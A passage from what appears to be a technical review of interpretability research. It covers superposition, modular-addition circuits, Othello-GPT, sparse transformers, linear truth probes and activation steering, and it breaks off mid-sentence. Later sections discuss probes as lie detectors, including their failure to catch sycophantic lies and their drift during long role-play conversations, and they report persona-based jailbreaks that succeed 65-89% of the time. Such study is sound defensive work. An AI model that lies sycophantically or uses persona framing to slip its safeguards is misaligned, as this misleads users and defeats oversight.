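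$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|W_j\|^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these fractions cluster at a few values:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
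| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30 dimensions split into small perpendicular subspaces with one shape in each, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

The arrangement changes when features are unequal or correlated. If one of five features becomes rarer than the rest, the pentagon first distorts. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer, the network abruptly drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that occur together end up at right angles if there is room, while features that never occur together end up opposite. If two correlated features have too little room, the network may store only their sum, with no separate direction for either.

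Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the neat geometry is partly specific to their model. They did show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber dimensions, though they built the sparsity into the data.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it real neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron responded to a single feature when features were active at least half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active at most 8% of the time. This suggests a link between crowding and polysemantic neurons, though, as noted earlier, Lecomte and colleagues showed how such neurons can also form without crowding.

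They trained similar autoencoders with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty that favours sparse hidden activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The penalty gradually concentrates the feature on one neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight. Sometimes two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of this overlap, so about five pairs should overlap. If the two features push the neuron in opposite directions, the output ReLU removes their interference, and training tends to leave them on the same neuron.

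The number of coincidences grows with the square of the number of features but falls only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. A network could therefore have far more neurons than features and still contain some polysemantic neurons, so widening a model wouldn't reliably get rid of them.

### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy autoencoder to investigate whether superposition could be the reason. They made some features more frequent than others, for example by making the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. The network represented only the most frequent features under strong decay, but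 represented all of them under a reversed version that pulls each feature's vector towards length 1.

Without superposition, the loss comes from the features left out. Their total frequency falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ with the width $m$ when $\alpha > 1$, and the loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. With superposition, the loss comes from interference and falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, in line with the earlier estimate for random directions. It falls faster when the frequencies are very uneven. At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width would cut the loss by about 13% without superposition and by half with it.

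The exponent of 0.91 mentioned earlier for real language models comes from this study, which covers four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In these models' output matrices, the squared overlap between token vectors also falls roughly as $1/m$. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

This agreement is suggestive, but wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of depth and width by dividing fixed parameter budgets between them in 152 ways. In their models, which had at most 50 million parameters, the best depth grew as the 0.46th power of the budget. Since the parameter count is roughly depth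 times width squared, the best width grew only as about the 0.27th power. Interference from limited width therefore can't fully explain how loss falls with model size, because if it did, the best models would be as wide and shallow as possible.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The autoencoders only have to return their input. With a network that computes something, researchers can try the harder task of working out its algorithm from the weights. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this for a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the count starts again at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer has one layer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and was trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers.

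The network picks a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. For each of them, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle: $a$ becomes $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, and likewise for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, by the rule $\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$ and its counterpart for the sine.
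3. The output weights turn the result back by each candidate answer $c$, which gives $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.
4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they were weighted equally, this wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the correct one.

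Several checks support the account. A sum of the predicted cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The map from neurons to logits relies almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value.

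The analysis also explains grokking, the sudden jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training data. This network fitted its training pairs early but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

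### The same sums by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm, or to several algorithms side by side. They called the version above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) lays out its steps. The network doesn't multiply sines and cosines. It simply averages the two points on the circle, which gives

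$$\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\bigl(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\bigr).$$

This midpoint lies at half the desired angle (or directly opposite, if the factor in front is negative). The MLP then doubles the angle, and the logits become $|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. The difference is in the first factor, which is zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then the centre, and this frequency gives no information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

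This seemed to contradict the hope that similar networks learn similar circuits. Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have since disputed it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers and described all the networks' solutions as versions of one scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the intersection of about $\log n$ such sets singles out the sum modulo $n$.

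In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group. In the supposed Clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance and formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

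If they are right, the best-known full description of a network's algorithm has one step wrong. The strongest checks by Nanda and colleagues concern the frequencies and the MLP's output, where the two algorithms largely agree. The algorithms differ in how they combine the angles before that point. A description can pass demanding ablation tests and still be wrong about a step that those tests don't isolate.

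The tools of analysis can also mislead. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent mess came from analyzing the networks with a Fourier transform designed for addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) amounts to adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. A transform that fits this structure shows that the network uses few frequencies and that its neurons fall into clean groups. Researchers knew enough group theory to try the right transform here, but they have no comparable theory for most of what a language model does.

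### A board game without a board

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to that player's colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet nearly all the moves the model predicted were legal.

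The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got less than 2% wrong. Othello-GPT therefore seemed to track the board without storing it linearly.

In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. Linear probes then read nearly every square correctly. Let $s$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when $st = 1$. The network stores $s$ along a direction, but a linear probe can't multiply $s$ by $t$ to recover the colour, and $s$ alone doesn't indicate colour when the data include both players' turns.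 The original linear probes may have recognised little more than which squares were empty.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe read a different colour on one square. The predicted moves changed to those legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got a similar effect by pushing the activation along the "mine"/"yours" direction. This is causal evidence (level L5 in the earlier table), but it does not show how the network computes which discs flip.

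A failed linear probe may mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels. In Othello, they could relabel the same 64 squares. Text has no complete list of properties to relabel, so the same mistake would be harder to notice in a language model.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

All of these networks are small because people have to analyze them by hand. An alternative is to train a language model whose internals are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

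To find circuits, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well when every other node is frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged performance on the task.

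The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching closing mark. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit.

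Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This description implies that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. Very long lists do cause this error, and they also cause it in dense models of similar ability. The prediction wasn't used to find the circuit, so this is a small example of L6 evidence, which is rare.

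Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but the researchers have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even at this scale, the circuits for harder tasks include some nodes with several roles.

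Readable sparse models do not make dense ones readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The tests covered only two hand-picked signals in a tiny model, but they suggest that sparse and dense models can share some structure.

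Larger models designed to be interpretable have so far aimed for less interpretability than small ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. An extra layer between the transformer and the output is trained on a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the sum accounts only for the step from concepts to words, and the transformer that computes the concepts is still dense.

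## Reading concepts from activations with probes

Researchers could test the Othello probes against a known board, but to look for a concept in a language model, they first have to label a set of texts themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, such work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to read word classes, semantic roles and sentence length from the activations of earlier networks. Later studies of places, dates and true statements in large language models became standard evidence for linear representation.

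### Two ways to find a direction

To build a probe for truth, one runs statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model and records the activation $h$ at one layer and one position, often the full stop. The model itself stays unchanged. Logistic regression then looks for the vector $w$ and the number $b$ for which

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

fits the labels best. For a number such as a latitude, linear regression does the same job.

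The difference of means requires no fitting. It is the model's average activation on true statements minus its average activation on false ones, $\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that in a two-dimensional layer, truth adds (1, 0) to the activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0). A second feature, whether the statement is about a capital city, adds (0.5, 0.5) if it is and (−0.5, −0.5) if it isn't.

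| Statement | Activation | Reading along the difference of means, (2, 0) | Reading along the logistic regression direction, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, capital | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| True, other city | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| False, capital | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| False, other city | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3 | −1 |

Both directions sort all four statements correctly. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, while the logistic regression direction is 45 degrees away from it because this cancels the influence of the second feature. Like the probe for "cat" in the earlier example, the logistic regression probe reads its feature without interference but differs from the direction along which the model stores it.

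*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression and recommends the difference of means, $\theta$, for finding directions. When the new data resemble the training data, replacing $\theta$ with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ improves the readings, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. With a little noise added to the example, this correction turns (2, 0) into nearly the direction logistic regression finds.

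### Held-out topics and control tasks

A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 adjustable weights, so it can fit any labels on up to 4,096 examples if their activations are linearly independent. Accuracy on the training examples therefore means very little, and the probe must be tested on new ones.

Testing a probe on new examples from the same source can't reveal whether it relies on an accidental correlation in the data. Suppose every true statement in the data is about a capital and every false one is about another city, so that only the first and last rows of the table remain. Both methods now give the direction (3, 1), a blend of the two features. A true statement about a capital scores 5, while a true statement about another city scores only 1. If the second feature were twice as strong, the statement about the other city would have a negative score, and the probe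 would classify it as false. A test on other topics or sentence forms can reveal this problem if the correlation is missing or reversed there.

Probes can also memorise words. A control task measures how much of the accuracy this explains. Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, such as 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Dortmund", and train the same kind of probe to predict them. Because the labels are random, any success on new sentences comes from recognising the words. Accuracy on the real property counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds accuracy on the control task.

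### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art through Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia models, and recorded the activation at the last token of each headline or name. They then used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. They also trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons to test whether a nonlinear probe could extract more information.

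The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. $R^2$ is the share of variance the probe explains on new names. The ranking error is the share of other names that the probe places closer to a name's correct point than it places the name itself. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Predicted property | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, nonlinear | Ranking error | Ranking error, whole block held out |
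|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The nonlinear probes barely outperform the linear ones, so nearly all the information about place and time that probes can recover from the activations is linearly readable. Probe accuracy rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off, and it is higher for larger models.

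The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise. A model might store only which country a place is in, with one direction per country. A probe could then assemble a map by assigning each direction its country's latitude, so the geography would come from the probe rather than the model. To test this, they removed one country (or state, borough, century, decade or year) at a time from the probe's training data. For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at its correct position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned coordinates of its own, which the probe must translate into degrees.

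Prompting the model for a place's location made little difference to the probes' accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated and combined versions. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements form visibly separate clusters when plotted along their two directions of greatest variance.

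In a more demanding test, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their counterparts with "smaller", were applied to the statements about Spanish words, which have little in common with the comparisons apart from being true or false. The probes classified more than 95% of these statements correctly in both larger models.

The plausibility of the text alone can't explain the probes' results. For plain statements about cities, truth correlates strongly (0.85) with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives the text. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to tell likely from unlikely continuations, and it did worse than chance at identifying true statements in data where truth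 and probability are negatively correlated. But since all the statements are uncontroversial, the experiments can't show whether the probes detect what is true or what is widely believed.

The truth direction was also less uniform than the main result suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates true from false statements containing "larger" is opposite to the one for statements containing "smaller", whereas in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement share one direction. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, presumably because it cancels features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

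### Truth probes on new data

Later tests usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements. At this depth the probe detects something like "this city and this country belong together", which indicates truth only in sentences without "not". The problem disappears in the middle layers, so researchers who study a single layer could conclude that the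 direction is general or that it isn't, depending on which layer they choose.

Errors on counting were more persistent. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the activations contain information that the simpler probe misses. Results for arithmetic were mixed. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the factual statements, yet probes trained on two-step calculations stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones. The harder statements are also longer, which may account for part of the decline.

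Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, probes trained with the question had directions almost at right angles to those of probes trained without it. The angles alone are weak evidence that the model stores truth differently when the question is present, because logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that vary in the data. But the probes trained without the question also lost accuracy when it was added, sharply in some layers, and this objection doesn't apply to that loss.

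Other results range from encouraging to poor:

- Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues summarise the outcome as strong transfer to logical variants of the statements and weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.
- Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied a related property, the correctness of the model's own answers. Their probes generally failed on new tasks, though some pairs of tasks overlapped.
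- Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying, in which the usual expectation of honesty is inverted, scored about 0.28 on the five types. Training on all the data together gave good results everywhere.

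The last finding helps to reconcile the others. A model can have a direction that separates true from false across many kinds of text, yet a probe trained on a narrow dataset can still learn a different direction that works only on similar data. Training the probe on varied data fixes this, but nobody can list every situation in which a deployed model might say something false.

### Not one-dimensional is not the same as not linear

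One direction may be enough to represent truth, which has two values, but the days of the week form a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that do not break down into independent one-dimensional ones, and found circular arrangements of the days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

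Representing the days of the week in calendar order takes two dimensions, because the order is a cycle in which Sunday is next to Monday. Linear probes can still read each day. If the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

The same applies to curves. On a straight line, a linear probe can separate earlier from later years, but it can't single out a period in the middle. If the line bends so that the 1960s lie at (−1, 0), the 1980s at (0, 1) and the 2000s at (1, 0), the first coordinate still gives the order and the second singles out the 1980s. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such bends in release dates and US place names that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. An ordinary probe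 predicts the year itself. Modell's method searches for the functions $f$ of the year that a linear probe can predict best, by minimising the average of

$$\bigl(f(\text{year}) - w\cdot h - b\bigr)^2$$

over $f$, $w$ and $b$ together, with the scale of $f$ fixed. In the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the best function is almost the year itself, as the earlier study would suggest. But there are more, and five of them together roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.44 each. For places, some of the functions single out individual US states. Time in this model is a curve through several dimensions, and the straight timeline of 2023 is one view of it.

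In 2025, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic reported a curve of this kind in a Claude model. To break text into lines of a fixed length, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and it represents this count along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Modell cites this work as part of the growing evidence that models represent continuous quantities this way.

Some networks use a truly nonlinear code. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues of GRUs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. These networks store a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. Suppose activations for position 1 are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those for position 2 around a circle of radius 2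 with the same centre. Both averages are at the centre, so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the two circles. A nonlinear probe can separate them by measuring the distance from the centre.

The onion representation found in GRUs refutes the strong hypothesis that neural networks store every feature linearly, but the result may not carry over to transformers. The exceptions that Lee and colleagues list for large language models are mostly features represented as circles or spirals. Their survey also covers a different kind of limit, reported in a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for relations between words that occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

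A circle on a plot can also lead readers to infer structure that the model doesn't have. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" move a day's activation slightly towards the previous day, as if points between days represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, taken from "late" and "early" phrases, changed it by one to two hours.

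Gupta and colleagues also looked for what else might fill the gaps. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text shifted all seven days together and left the gaps largely empty. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are already discrete, so this may not carry over to colours or dates.

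### When a direction changes its meaning during a conversation

Nearly all of these probes saw only short texts. In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what happens to them in longer ones. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions on general knowledge, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, added each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression probe learned to tell factual from non-factual answers. If $\varphi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

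$$\sum_i \bigl[\varphi(q_i, a_i^{\text{factual}}) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^{\text{non-factual}})\bigr].$$

A negative margin means that the probe, on balance, scores the wrong answers as more factual.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After a few turns the margin was negative, even for general-knowledge questions. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also flipped. This might mean only that the probes had learned which answer is expected. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that still worked after the reversal.

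They then inserted ready-made conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin for general-knowledge questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic changed sign in both cases. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general knowledge.

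Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- A conversation that Gemma itself produced had a similar effect to one written in advance.
- When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings swung back and forth with the side whose turn it was.
- Science-fiction stories that the model told at the user's request had much less effect.
- The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker flip, and the 4-billion one little change.
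- Another developer's model, Qwen3 14B, showed the opposite-day flip but answered the harder questions too poorly for the other tests.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and this explanation fits the argument and the stories well. But the evidence comes from a few conversations, and the label "factual" is debatable for questions about machine consciousness, although it is clearer for the chakra questions. The experiments also don't rule out some other direction that stays stable.

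Even so, the result is a problem for using a probe trained on short prompts as a lie detector. A lie detector is useful mainly when it disagrees with what the model says, but here the probe's readings changed with the model's answers. Testing the probe on general-knowledge questions halfway through the conversation would not have revealed the problem, because it still worked on those.

### Readable, but not necessarily used

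A linear probe that works on new data supports a claim of accessibility (L2). It doesn't identify the model's own direction (L3), since two equally accurate probes can point in different directions, as in the table of four statements. It also doesn't show that later layers use the feature, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out about their own maps.

Marks and Tegmark found that probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their effect on a model. They trained logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on statements about cities, and the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE", on a scale where 1 is its confidence on true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the shift was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the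 difference of means. A difference-of-means direction for likely versus unlikely text produced a shift of 0.70, although it classified statements as true or false poorly.

However, good separation does seem to help steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the difference-of-means direction.

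## Changing behaviour by moving activations along a direction

A probe can read a concept from a direction that no later layer uses. Researchers therefore test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by changing the activation along it while the model runs and comparing the outputs. This method leaves the weights unchanged and needs only one vector, often the difference between the mean activations on two sets of inputs.

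### Adding a direction or projecting it out

Let $h$ be the activation at one layer and position, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and directional ablation projects it out:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v \quad\text{(ablation)}.$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $h$ has a component of 2 along $v$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along $v$ is 5, while ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation gives every activation the same component along $v$, so this direction no longer carries any information about the input to later layers.

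Projecting out one feature can disturb others. In the earlier example, a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A happy text without a cat has the activation (1, 1), and projecting out the "cat" direction changes this to (0, 1). The correct probe for "cat" then returns −1 instead of 0. Projecting out a direction also sets the activation's extent along it to 0, which may be an unusual value. If activations on ordinary text extend about 5 along the direction, setting the extent to 0 is a large change, and replacing it with the average does less damage.

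The choice of layer matters because a model must compute a feature before later layers can use it, and some layers must remain for the feature to affect the output. In the studies of sentiment and toxic language that Lee and colleagues survey, probing and steering both worked best in the middle layers. Ablation at a single layer may fail because a later layer writes the feature back into the residual stream, so researchers often ablate at many layers.

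Using the raw difference of means as the vector gives the steering strength a natural unit, since a multiplier of 1 moves the average activation of the negative examples exactly onto that of the positive ones. Much larger multipliers produce activations unlike any the later layers processed in training, and the text becomes less fluent.

A change in the output therefore means little without controls. The simplest control is to add a random direction of the same length at the same layer, which shows how much a change of that size affects the output by itself. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model stores, so the tested direction can easily have a larger effect. The direction of a real but unrelated feature is a stricter control. Researchers can also reverse the sign of the tested direction, since general disruption would not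 produce opposite effects. Tests of general ability show what else the intervention breaks. Researchers should choose the intervention's strength using different prompts from those they report.

### Sentiment, character and emotion

Sentiment was one of the first abstract concepts that researchers steered. According to Lee and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2023) shifted text from negative to positive sentiment in four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models.

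Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. The method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically collects the model's activations for two contrasting groups of responses. The vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Adding it strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, for example after fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Researchers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far activations extend along the vector. Later work built ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

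Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked whether a chatbot's default character has a direction too. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a vector for that role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. In all three models, the main dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst, and the default assistant was close to the reviewer and analyst end. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

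Steering away from the assistant persona made all three models more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When Qwen was assigned the role of an economist and asked about its origins, it named its developer without steering. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also affects safety. Lu and colleagues tested models with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Between 65% and 89% succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the same kinds of request without a persona. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly by making the models redirect their answers to something harmless rather than refuse.

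Constant steering pushes the model even when it is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which sets a minimum $\tau$ for the extent along the axis:

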